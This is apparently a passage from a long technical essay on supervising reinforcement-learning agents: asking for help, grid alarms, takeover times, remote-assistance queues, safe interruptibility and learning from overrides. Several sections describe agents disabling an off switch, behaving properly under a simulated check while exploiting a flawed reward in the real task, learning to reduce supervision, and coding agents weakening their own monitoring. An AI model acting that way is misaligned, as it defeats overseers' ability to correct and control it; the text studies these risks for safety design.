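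Flip-Team was also given the costs and the schedule for *p* in advance. For practical use, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* by counting how often the person overrides the agent when they have the chance. A low count could mean the person is inattentive, or that the agent rarely needs correcting.

### How an agent decides to ask

If the person cannot watch everything, the agent has to ask for help. The basic procedure is short:

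1. The agent picks its preferred action and calculates a score for how well it expects to do.
2. If the score is above a threshold, it acts.
3. If the score is below the threshold and somebody is available, it asks, and the person acts or advises.
4. The system stores the answer, so that the agent can learn from it.

Methods differ mainly in the score they use. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020), the score is the value Q of the best available action. If Q falls below a set number, an expert plays that turn. The agent asked constantly at first, because it had not yet learned that any action was good, and began to work alone after about ten episodes. However, Q can also be low when the agent has no doubt to resolve, such as when defeat is certain.

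A better score measures uncertainty. The agent in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), called HULA, estimates how much its return could vary from the current state. Suppose one route always earns 10 points, and another earns 20 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 10, but the variance is 0 for the first and 100 for the second, so the agent would ask on the second route. Like Q, the variance can be learned one step at a time, by moving the estimate for each state towards

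(error in the value estimate)² + γ² × variance at the next state

HULA needs no expert during training. The study compared it with an agent that learned when to ask for help by being penalised for every request. Training each of those agents required about 70,000 calls to an expert, or 875 hours of a person's time at 45 seconds a call. The two did about equally well with the same number of calls, but the penalised agent learned to head for places where it would get help, while HULA steered around uncertain places. Variance is a limited guide to when to ask for help, because some of it comes from chance, which an expert can't change.

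Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account as well. In this approach, a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. If a mistake costs *M* and asking costs *c*, the system should ask when

agent's error rate × M > person's error rate × M + c

If the agent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases like this one and the person in 4 per cent, and a mistake does 100 units of harm, asking the person reduces the expected harm by 6 units. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it does 3 units of harm itself, but not if it does 8. If the person is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the agent should not ask, however unsure it is. This logic matches the condition for a useful veto, applied to one case at a time.

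Asking an expert also causes more delay when the expert is busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that defer to experts who can handle only a limited number of cases. Each request lengthens the queue for the next one, so the system has to learn to ask less often when the queue is long.

### Guarantees and confident mistakes

Ordinary trial and error does not prevent irreversible mistakes. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise states they could not get out of, such as when they had pushed an object off the table. The robots learned to avoid these states and asked for help if they entered one. This reduced human interventions, but the method suits a laboratory, where somebody can put the object back.

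*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate forever or almost certainly cause irreparable harm. It can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then asks whenever its situation is too unlike those in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Over time, both the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the guarantee to cover high reward as well as safety, for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment.

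These proofs assume that a competent mentor is available to answer. They also assume that the agent can tell which situations are similar, and an agent that can't may make a mistake with confidence. The Nashville agents' inputs did not include the legal speed limit, so they could not distinguish light traffic on a stretch with a lower limit from light traffic anywhere else. Any measure of doubt based on the same inputs would have stayed low, so the agents would never have requested help before choosing an illegal speed.

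Learning from answers does not fix this, because the agent gets answers only for the cases it refers to a person. A designer can send a random sample of confident decisions to a reviewer, but this finds errors slowly. If an agent makes 1,000 confident decisions a day and 2 per cent are wrong, reviewing a random 1 per cent of them will find about one error every five days. A check that does not depend on the agent's confidence, such as a safety guard or a simulator, is a better defence against known dangers.

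### Warning a power-grid operator

The most detailed test of agents asking for help in a control-room task is a 2021 competition described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). It attracted 100 participants, and the task was to build an agent that could run a simulated power grid and warn an operator before the agent failed.

Each agent faced 24 week-long scenarios and made a decision every five minutes. It could choose among more than 70,000 ways to switch lines and reconfigure substations, and could also adjust power stations. An opposing program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If a line stayed overloaded for too long, it disconnected automatically, which could overload others. The scenario ended as soon as any customers lost power.

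An agent could raise an alarm at any step, naming one of three regions. Marot and colleagues modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points, because people stop responding to alarms that come too often. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent with a full budget could therefore send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

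The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, which Marot and colleagues judged long enough for an operator to study the problem. Alarms less than 10 minutes ahead were too late, and those more than an hour ahead were too vague. The alarm score worked as follows:

| Outcome | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout after a valid alarm | 100 × (1 − minutes from the ideal time ÷ 25) × region factor |
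| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

The region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. By this formula, an alarm raised 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong region would earn about 40 points. In the published results, such an alarm earned 56. That score and all the others fit a more lenient version of the formula, in which the fraction is squared. The alarm score made up 30 per cent of an agent's total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

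The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. The winner also raised an alarm before its other three blackouts, but only 10 minutes ahead, often after the opponent had cut an important line. Whether an alarm gives enough warning therefore depends on how quickly the operator can act.

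Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms identified the region where the trouble was. Guessing would have got about three right, although nine alarms are too few to show that the agents were worse than chance. The winning agent also raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, but had only eight blackouts. Some of the extra alarms probably marked real dangers that the agent then escaped, but an operator would have had to look into every alarm.

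The winner used a neural network to predict the effects of its actions, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones, so it was not a pure reinforcement-learning agent. It raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. This rule explains much of its success, because the agent does not need a person's help with an overload it can fix.

Marot and colleagues then tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to choose good remedies. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave successful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. Simulating the loss of further lines raised these figures to 21 and 13. A capable agent's failures are harder to predict because it has already dealt with the obvious ones. A designer who improves an agent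 may therefore need to redesign its alarms too.

The competition used an equation in place of a human operator, and the alarms had no effect on the grid. It therefore measured the timing of warnings, and a trial with real operators would have to show whether they can use them. Agents have since become much better at keeping a grid running. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, report one that survived 98.43 per cent of the steps on a smaller test grid with 14 substations. Their study did not test warnings.

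### How long a person needs

A driver has only seconds to respond, while a grid operator may have half an hour. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or another device. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers in a simulator who had no need to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

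These times generally end when the driver first takes hold of the wheel, steers or brakes. The driver may need longer to understand the traffic well enough to drive safely.

A 4-second warning is too short for a driver who needs 7 seconds to take control, even though the average is 2.7 seconds. If the agent stops driving when the warning ends, nobody controls the car for the next 3 seconds. At 30 metres a second (about 67 mph), it travels 90 metres in that time.

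A longer warning would help, but an agent cannot warn of a danger before it detects one. It therefore needs a fallback that works without the person. The agent should keep control until the person has taken over, and if they don't, it should slow down and stop somewhere safe. It must be able to carry out the fallback in the same situation that made it request a handover. An agent that can't find its way past a crash may still be able to pull over, but one whose cameras have failed may not. An aircraft cannot stop, so its fallback might be a holding pattern that a planner has already checked for conflicts.

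The drone task in Flip-Team lasted three seconds, and control changed hands almost twice on average. Given the takeover times above, many people would have spent all three seconds on their first takeover.

### When many agents ask at once

One person can assist several agents if each rarely needs help. Suppose a company runs 300 agents, each of which asks for help every 20 minutes and needs it for 45 seconds. That makes 15 requests a minute, and the number of people busy at any moment is on average

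15 requests a minute × 0.75 minutes = 11.25

If requests triple, 34 people will be busy. These are averages, and a team of exactly that size would have long queues because requests sometimes arrive close together. The waiting times in the first two rows below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that some take longer than others.

| Requests from each agent | People on duty | Average wait |
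|---|---|---|
| One every 20 minutes | 12 | About 46 seconds |
| One every 20 minutes | 15 | About 3 seconds |
| Three every 20 minutes | 15 | More than 7 minutes |

Adding three people almost removes the wait in normal conditions but helps little when requests triple. Fifteen people can answer 20 requests a minute, but 300 working agents would then send 45. If each agent stops while it waits, the queue grows until about 150 are stopped, at which point the rest send requests only as fast as the team can answer them.

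A company can plan for random variation in requests for help, because many agents are unlikely to need help in the same minute by chance. But a storm or a power cut gives them all a reason to ask at once. Each request may be sensible on its own, yet together they can leave every agent without an answer. The designer should therefore test the threshold for requesting help on the whole fleet, with a realistic number of people to respond.

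### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car might still send a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion.

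The city reports worse disruption. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the phone line for emergency services 31 times, and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

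Waymo's staff answer requests for information from its cars but do not drive them. According to a company letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), a car keeps control while it waits for an answer and may reject the answer it receives. It sometimes sends a request even when it could proceed confidently, and it resolves most requests itself before anybody replies. If it loses its connection, it is meant to pull over somewhere safe.

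A system needs this kind of fallback when people are slow to respond, but the power cut exposed a weakness in it. A car that waits at a junction may be safe from a collision but still block an ambulance. The cars also got in each other's way. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

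Letting a car reject remote advice has not always worked either. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

The power cut is good evidence about queues, but it does not show that reinforcement learning leads agents to ask too often. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to train its driving software in simulation, and that a separate layer on the car checks each planned path. In a later post, Waymo (2026) added that the simulated traffic must react to the car for this training to work. The company has not explained how a car decides to request confirmation, but it writes that it established the confirmation protocols "out of an abundance of caution"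 during its early deployment. That sounds more like a rule that engineers chose than one that an agent learned.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software determines when a car requests human help. Waymo's remedy included a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This is sensible, since many cars were sending much the same request and one answer could serve them all.

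Staffing also affects how long cars wait for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. If each request took 45 seconds, they could answer about 93 a minute. If 1,500 cars had asked at once, the last would have waited 16 minutes, even with every assistant working on San Francisco. Waymo reports only that an average answer takes "a matter of seconds", so the actual wait may be much shorter.

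The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars. Waymo recalled all of them in November 2026, partly because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Floods, like power cuts, affect many cars at once. Earlier in November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and held up traffic, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

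Nobody outside these companies can calculate how many assistants such an event would require. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven of the companies how often their vehicles request help, and all declined to answer.

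## Overrides and what they teach the agent

An operator overrides an agent to change what happens next. If the agent is still learning, or if engineers later retrain it on the logs, the override also becomes training data and can change the agent's behaviour long afterwards.

### What a stop does to the agent's estimates

Suppose an agent can choose option A, which earns 10 points, or option B, which earns 6. An operator never stops B but stops A half the time, and the agent earns nothing when A is stopped.

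One kind of agent credits A with whatever reward follows choosing it, even when the operator stops the action. Half its attempts go ahead and earn 10, and the stopped half earn 0, so its estimate for A settles at 5 and it switches to B. Another kind learns only from the actions that took effect. It treats a stopped attempt as an example of stopping, so its estimate for A doesn't change. A earns 10 whenever it goes ahead, so this agent keeps choosing A and the operator has to keep stopping it.

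Now add option C, which earns 9 and which the operator stops only one time in ten.

| Option | Points if it goes ahead | Chance of a stop | Estimate if stops count against it | Estimate from executed actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0% | 6 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 10% | 8.1 | 9 |

The agent that counts stops now prefers C, and would do so as long as the operator stopped C less than a third of the time. It needs no concept of an operator for this, because C earns more on average. If the operator rarely stops C because C is safer, the agent has learned what the operator wanted. But the numbers would be the same if the operator rarely stopped C because problems with it were harder to notice, and then the agent would have learned to reduce its own supervision.

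### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry them in from outside. It gets more reward for carrying, but it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and bring it inside. These shutdowns give the robot a reason to stay indoors, although the rain has nothing to do with how well it carries boxes.

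Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy, and not as an event in the world. While the agent is interruptible, the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s* is

θ × I(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's normal policy and π_INT is the policy that replaces it during an interruption, such as "stop moving". I(s) is the chance that the situation, or a signal from the operator, calls for an interruption, and θ limits how often the interruption takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to choose what would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

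Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning, the method behind the Q values described earlier, moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the *best* action in the next state. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action that *actually came next*. Suppose option A takes two steps, and the operator stops the agent halfway on half its attempts. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning gives starting A a value of 10, because the best next action is to continue. Sarsa gives it a value of 5, the average across interrupted and completed attempts, and learns not to start.

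Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, so that it uses the next action the agent's own policy would have picked. They also proved that an idealised agent, which no computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. This is a counterexample to the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off.

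### When something else changes the action

An operator may override an agent's action, a safety guard may block it, or a worn motor may fail to carry it out. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, cover all of these cases by adding one function to the usual description of a task. The function gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. They also compare four learning methods, including evolution strategies, which try out complete policies and repeatedly adjust them to increase reward.

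In one small grid world, the agent could disable an off switch to prevent a supervisor from stopping it. In another, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random.

| Learning method | Changes to its actions that it takes into account | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, using the next action its own policy would pick | None | No | Yes |
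| Sarsa, using the next action executed | Those at later steps | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | All | Yes | No |

None of the methods behaved well in both tests. An agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself, because both appear in its data as a replaced action. Recording the two differently solves this. If the log stores the action the drunken agent chose, rather than the random one that replaced it, the randomness becomes part of how the world works, and even Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Similarly, an agent controlling a cooling system should learn to expect a sticking valve but not its operator's overrides.

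A further test gave the agents a flawed reward that they could exploit in both a simulated task and a real one. The supervisor ran each policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the policy exploited the flaw in simulation. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both tasks, and the supervisor kept catching it. Evolution strategies earned the highest reward with a policy that behaved properly in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method behaved this way in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, although it earns less, because the supervisor can see from its behaviour that the reward is wrong.

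These toy problems show what an incentive can do, but not how often it matters in practice. According to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two software agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken their own monitoring. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" for it.

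Later theory suggests that adjusting the reward will not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in a general class of problems that include a shutdown action, no single reward total can satisfy all five standard requirements for an agent that accepts correction. It proposes ranking separate objectives in a fixed order, with safety ahead of the task.

### What the guarantees assume

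The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely many times, which on a power grid would include the actions that cause blackouts.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof also requires the stop button to fail sometimes, because an agent that is always interrupted in some state never learns what reward its own choice there would have brought. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n, where *n* is the number of visits to the state and *c* is at most 1. With *c* at 1, the button would fail one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. Few operators of physical systems would accept that. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the failure rate could fall faster.

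The reward also has to be correct, because an agent that ignores overrides will keep pursuing a flawed one. Finally, the proofs concern agents that store a separate value for each action in each state. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an override in one state can affect its estimates for others. Orseau and Armstrong were also unsure whether methods that adjust a policy directly, like the one used to train the Nashville speed-limit agents, could easily be made safely interruptible.

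An agent that stops learning before deployment avoids most of this. It needs no further exploration, its button can work every time, and it cannot learn from overrides. Orseau and Armstrong also note that one can train an agent to its best policy and add interruptions afterwards, and that the difficulty arises with agents that keep learning. But freezing the agent does not correct its reward, and it preserves any habits the agent learned from overrides during training. If engineers use the override logs to train the next version, the agent still learns from its operators, but more slowly.

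### Treating an override as a sign of error

The warehouse robot should ignore its interruptions because rain caused them. But when an operator steps in because the agent has made a mistake, ignoring the interruption wastes useful information. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for learning from this second kind of interruption. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and it needs no other reward.

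Unlike with corrections collected deliberately for training, the agent learns from *when* the person stepped in and does not have to copy what they did. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, something has already gone wrong, and it would be better for the agent to learn to avoid getting so close than to learn to brake hard. RLIF penalises the step before the takeover, which lets the agent find its own way of avoiding the situation, and this may be better than the driver's.

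It depends on people stepping in more often when the agent's action is bad. Luo and colleagues tested this with programs in place of people. In one condition, the program usually stepped in when it judged its own action to be better than the agent's. In the other, it stepped in at random. For a simulated walking robot, with 100 as the score of a very good controller, the results were:

| Skill of the program that took over | Score with well-timed interventions | Score with random interventions |
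|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 |

When takeovers came at random times, the agent ended up about as good as whoever took over, but with good timing it learned to walk well even from a program that could barely walk. Results with random timing varied widely between runs, and random timing did much less harm for a hopping robot. In a test with a real person and a real robot arm, the agent learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

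An agent that only avoids interventions may also avoid the task. In the first example, the values under RLIF would be −0.5 for A, −0.1 for C and 0 for B, but doing nothing would also score 0. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) demonstrated this with a simulated lunar lander in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Their supervisor stepped in when the lander came down too fast near the ground, and the agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground.

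Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by comparing the best and worst of the policies that minimize interventions. Only one policy remains if the supervisor objects to every departure from the best action, but a great many remain, and most may be useless, if the supervisor objects only to a single bad action in a single state. For example, a traffic agent that people override only for abrupt changes could avoid overrides by displaying 30 mph all day.

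Their remedy is to start from a policy that already does the task moderately well, and to penalise the agent for moving away from that policy as well as for interventions. With this change, the lander landed. Where designers can write down a reward for the task, keeping that reward alongside the intervention penalty serves the same purpose.

### When people intervene wrongly, late or inconsistently

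The hypothetical reviewer from the discussion of vetoes overturned 12 wrong decisions and about 29 correct ones, so treating each override as proof of an error would be wrong about seven times out of ten.

Average penalties are more reliable. That reviewer overturned 60 per cent of wrong decisions but only 3 per cent of correct ones. With a penalty of 1 for each override, a wrong action would receive an average penalty of 0.6 and a correct one 0.03, so the agent could still tell them apart. This works only if the reviewer's mistakes are scattered. If operators regularly reject one sound but unfamiliar remedy, the agent will learn to stop using it. Missed errors matter too, because the agent receives the same 0 whether the operator approved of an action or wasn't looking.

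Late interventions also teach the wrong lesson. If an operator grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data with different delays, with a program acting as the expert. The humanoid scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones. Its runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

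Penalizing each of the 30 steps before a takeover worked badly when Zhu and colleagues tried it, probably because many of those steps were harmless. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead makes the penalty largest just before the takeover and smaller for earlier steps. It also counts only the first few takeovers in an attempt, so that penalties do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

Zhu and colleagues' own method asks people how late they were. After an intervention, the expert puts it on a four-level scale:

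1. The agent had made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps, or had slowed badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the expert could not save it.

The system then compares stretches of driving. If the expert intervened in one stretch despite reacting slowly, but did not intervene in another while at least as alert, the first was probably worse. A network learns from many such comparisons which actions lead to trouble. On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, against 85 per cent for cars that only copied the corrections. When the researchers replaced the experts' labels with rough guesses, the figure was 58 per cent. The improvement was much smaller at a simulated junction (40 per cent against 45). The highway result required more than 2,200 interventions.

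People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the timings differed by over a third of a second from one viewing to another. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a completely different action to be blamed.

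Their method learns the range of results each action might have, while ordinary methods learn only the average. During training, it tries the actions whose poorer outcomes are least bad. It succeeded in 94 per cent of trials of a simulated box-arranging task, far more than RLIF. Part of the gain may come from handling rare rewards better, since the method does not directly measure the operators' inconsistency.

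### Which action to record

A designer who wants to learn from overrides must first decide how to log them, because nobody can reconstruct a missing action later. The literature gives conflicting advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning from the executed action, because that action produced the result. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends storing the proposed action when a fixed guard made the change. A fixed guard always turns the same proposal in the same state into the same action, so the agent can learn about it as it would any other part of the world.

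Either approach can work, but mixing them causes problems. If an agent learns values for executed actions and then uses them to choose among proposals that the guard never lets through, it relies on estimates it has never tested.

The argument for storing proposed actions doesn't carry over to human overrides, because a person may stop an action one day and allow it the next. In the first example, an agent trained on the proposed action values A at 5 and moves to C, while one trained on the executed action keeps choosing A. It is best to store both actions, along with who or what made the change and why. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps both when a guard overrides the agent, using proposed actions to train the policy and executed ones to train a model of the world.

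Deleting the overridden steps can bias what the agent learns, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. If dispatchers stop a remedy only during storms, deleting those cases leaves only its results in calm weather, so the remedy will look safer than it is.

### Whether to penalise

Penalties make sense for fixed guards. Suppose the legal maximum on a stretch of road is 50 mph, and a guard lowers any higher choice to 50. Choices of 60 and 70 then have identical results, so the agent has no reason to prefer 60. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. A penalty equal to the size of the correction subtracts 20 from the agent's reward for choosing 70, 10 for choosing 60 and nothing for choosing 50, which gives the agent a reason to choose a lower speed. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), combining such a penalty with a guard during training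 should lead the agent to stop proposing unsafe actions altogether.

Penalising an agent for blocked actions is safe only if the agent cannot avoid the penalty without proposing an acceptable action. Langlois and Everitt cite *Trial without Error*, in which the blocker was a trained network and the agent learned unacceptable actions that the blocker failed to recognise.

Penalising human overrides is riskier because the agent may be able to affect how often it is overridden. With a penalty of 2 points per stop, A falls from 5 to 4 but C falls only from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty would have to exceed 21 points, more than twice the largest reward, before the agent preferred B. It therefore makes sense to penalise an override only after someone has confirmed that the agent was wrong.

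### Whether to learn online

An agent that learns while it runs can respond to an override within minutes, but it also learns from mistaken overrides before anybody has checked them. For a system that can cause serious harm, freezing the policy, collecting overrides, and retraining at intervals is safer. The agent will repeat its mistakes until it is retrained, so operators need a way to add a temporary limit.

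*Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent retrained with the guard switched on may come to rely on it. This is acceptable if the guard will always be there, but if it might fail or be removed, the agent should also learn to propose safe actions by itself.

### Who reviews the overrides

The operator should give the reason for an override, because nobody else may know about the phone call or the smell of burning that prompted it. The explanation can wait until the situation is under control. Zhu and colleagues questioned their experts after each intervention, but they note that the questions could be asked at the end of data collection instead. Such a delay would suit a control room better than having the operator fill in a form during an emergency.

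Somebody else should then judge whether the override was right. This is hard because the log records what happened after the replacement, not what the agent's action would have done. If a good simulator exists, an engineer can run the original action through it. Otherwise, an experienced operator who was not on duty can review the case without being told the outcome. Some cases will remain unclear, and it is better to leave those out of the penalties than to guess.

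The reviewers' conclusion determines what the next version of the agent should learn:

| Why the action changed | What the agent should learn | How to use the record |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed guard blocked it | To propose something acceptable | Proposed action, with a penalty for the size of the correction |
| The operator corrected a real mistake | To avoid what led to it | A penalty that fades over the preceding steps; the operator's action as an example if it was good |
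| The operator had an outside reason, such as roadworks | Nothing about the operator | Executed action, no penalty |
| The operator was mistaken | Nothing about the operator | Executed action, no penalty |
| Equipment failed to carry it out | To expect the fault | Proposed action and its actual result |

Near Nashville, almost all the safety guard's records would belong in the first row. A reviewer could deal with them as a group and spend their time on the overrides people made.

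### How control returns

A frozen agent that regains control in the same situation will normally choose the same action again. The operator therefore has to wait until the cause of the override has passed, or leave a limit in place, as the Nashville staff do when they lower the maximum speed during roadworks. The agent should start from the current state of the system, because a plan it made before the override may no longer suit the new conditions.

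Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, guidance for developers of software agents, advises against retrying blocked work automatically. The person responsible should first compare the agent's actions with the intended work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever controls an agent's environment responsible for reversing its effects. On a railway or a power grid, this means naming in advance who will put trains back on their routes or reconnect lines. The Consensus also recommends building override mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, with milder options than a full shutdown, such as slowing or pausing the agent.

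Planned handovers need different treatment. Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that somebody interrupts for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. A safely interruptible agent acts as if no interruption were coming, so it could be halfway through a delicate job when the interruption comes. They left this problem open. One practical approach is to include the time until the next handover in the agent's state and treat the stop as part of the task, so that the agent learns to finish its work beforehand. The agent then has no reason to interfere with its operator, as long as its actions cannot change the schedule.

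## Keeping the operator's judgement effective

The reviewer in the earlier veto example caught 60 per cent of the agent's errors and overturned 3 per cent of its correct decisions, but neither rate stays fixed. After watching a reliable agent for a year, a reviewer may over-rely on it and catch far fewer errors than in the first week. A reviewer who has just seen the agent make an obvious mistake may under-rely on it for a while, rejecting more of its correct decisions.

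A good display helps people tell the agent's good decisions from bad ones. Simply getting people to accept more of the agent's decisions reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

Few of the experiments on operators' judgement used an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most used conventional automation, statistical models or image recognition, and the newest figures come from language-model agents that write software. Operators probably get bored in much the same way whatever makes the decisions. But a learned policy's decisions come without reasons, and its mistakes can be stranger than those of a fixed rule, so supervising one may be harder than results from simpler systems suggest.

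### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants under conventional automatic control. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

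Bainbridge also saw in these plants the contradiction that Green found in government agencies: people have to check a system that was installed because it outperforms them. Operators cannot follow the system's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a failing transformer pulls the voltage down a little more each hour, and an agent offsets this with a battery. The voltage stays level all afternoon while the battery's output climbs from 20 to 95 per cent of its maximum. An operator who sees only the voltage has no warning until the battery reaches its limit and the voltage starts to fall. A display should therefore show both the reading and how much the agent is doing to keep it normal.

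In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments with automated systems and decision aids. People checked the automation too little when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not correct it.

Paying less attention to a reliable agent is sensible up to a point. If the agent has handled the last 5,000 decisions well and the phone is ringing, the operator is nearly always right to answer the phone. Telling operators to concentrate is therefore a weak remedy. Bainbridge's remedy was to use automatic alarms for the monitoring, but this leaves open who would notice if the alarms failed.

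### Explanations, confidence and thinking first

Explaining a recommendation may not help people judge it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using text classifiers about as accurate as the people they advised. The advice improved people's answers, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

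Average accuracy can hide this change. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and people who reject one find a correct answer themselves 60 per cent of the time. In this invented example, explanations raise acceptance of both kinds:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
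| Correct final answers | 79 | 80 |

The team now scores one point higher but accepts four more wrong recommendations, a 50% increase. On a power grid, those mistakes could matter far more than the one-point gain.

Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes and a simulated AI's suggested solutions. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the solution easier to check. A list of the inputs that influenced a speed limit doesn't make checking easier, because the operator still has to judge whether the limit suits the traffic.

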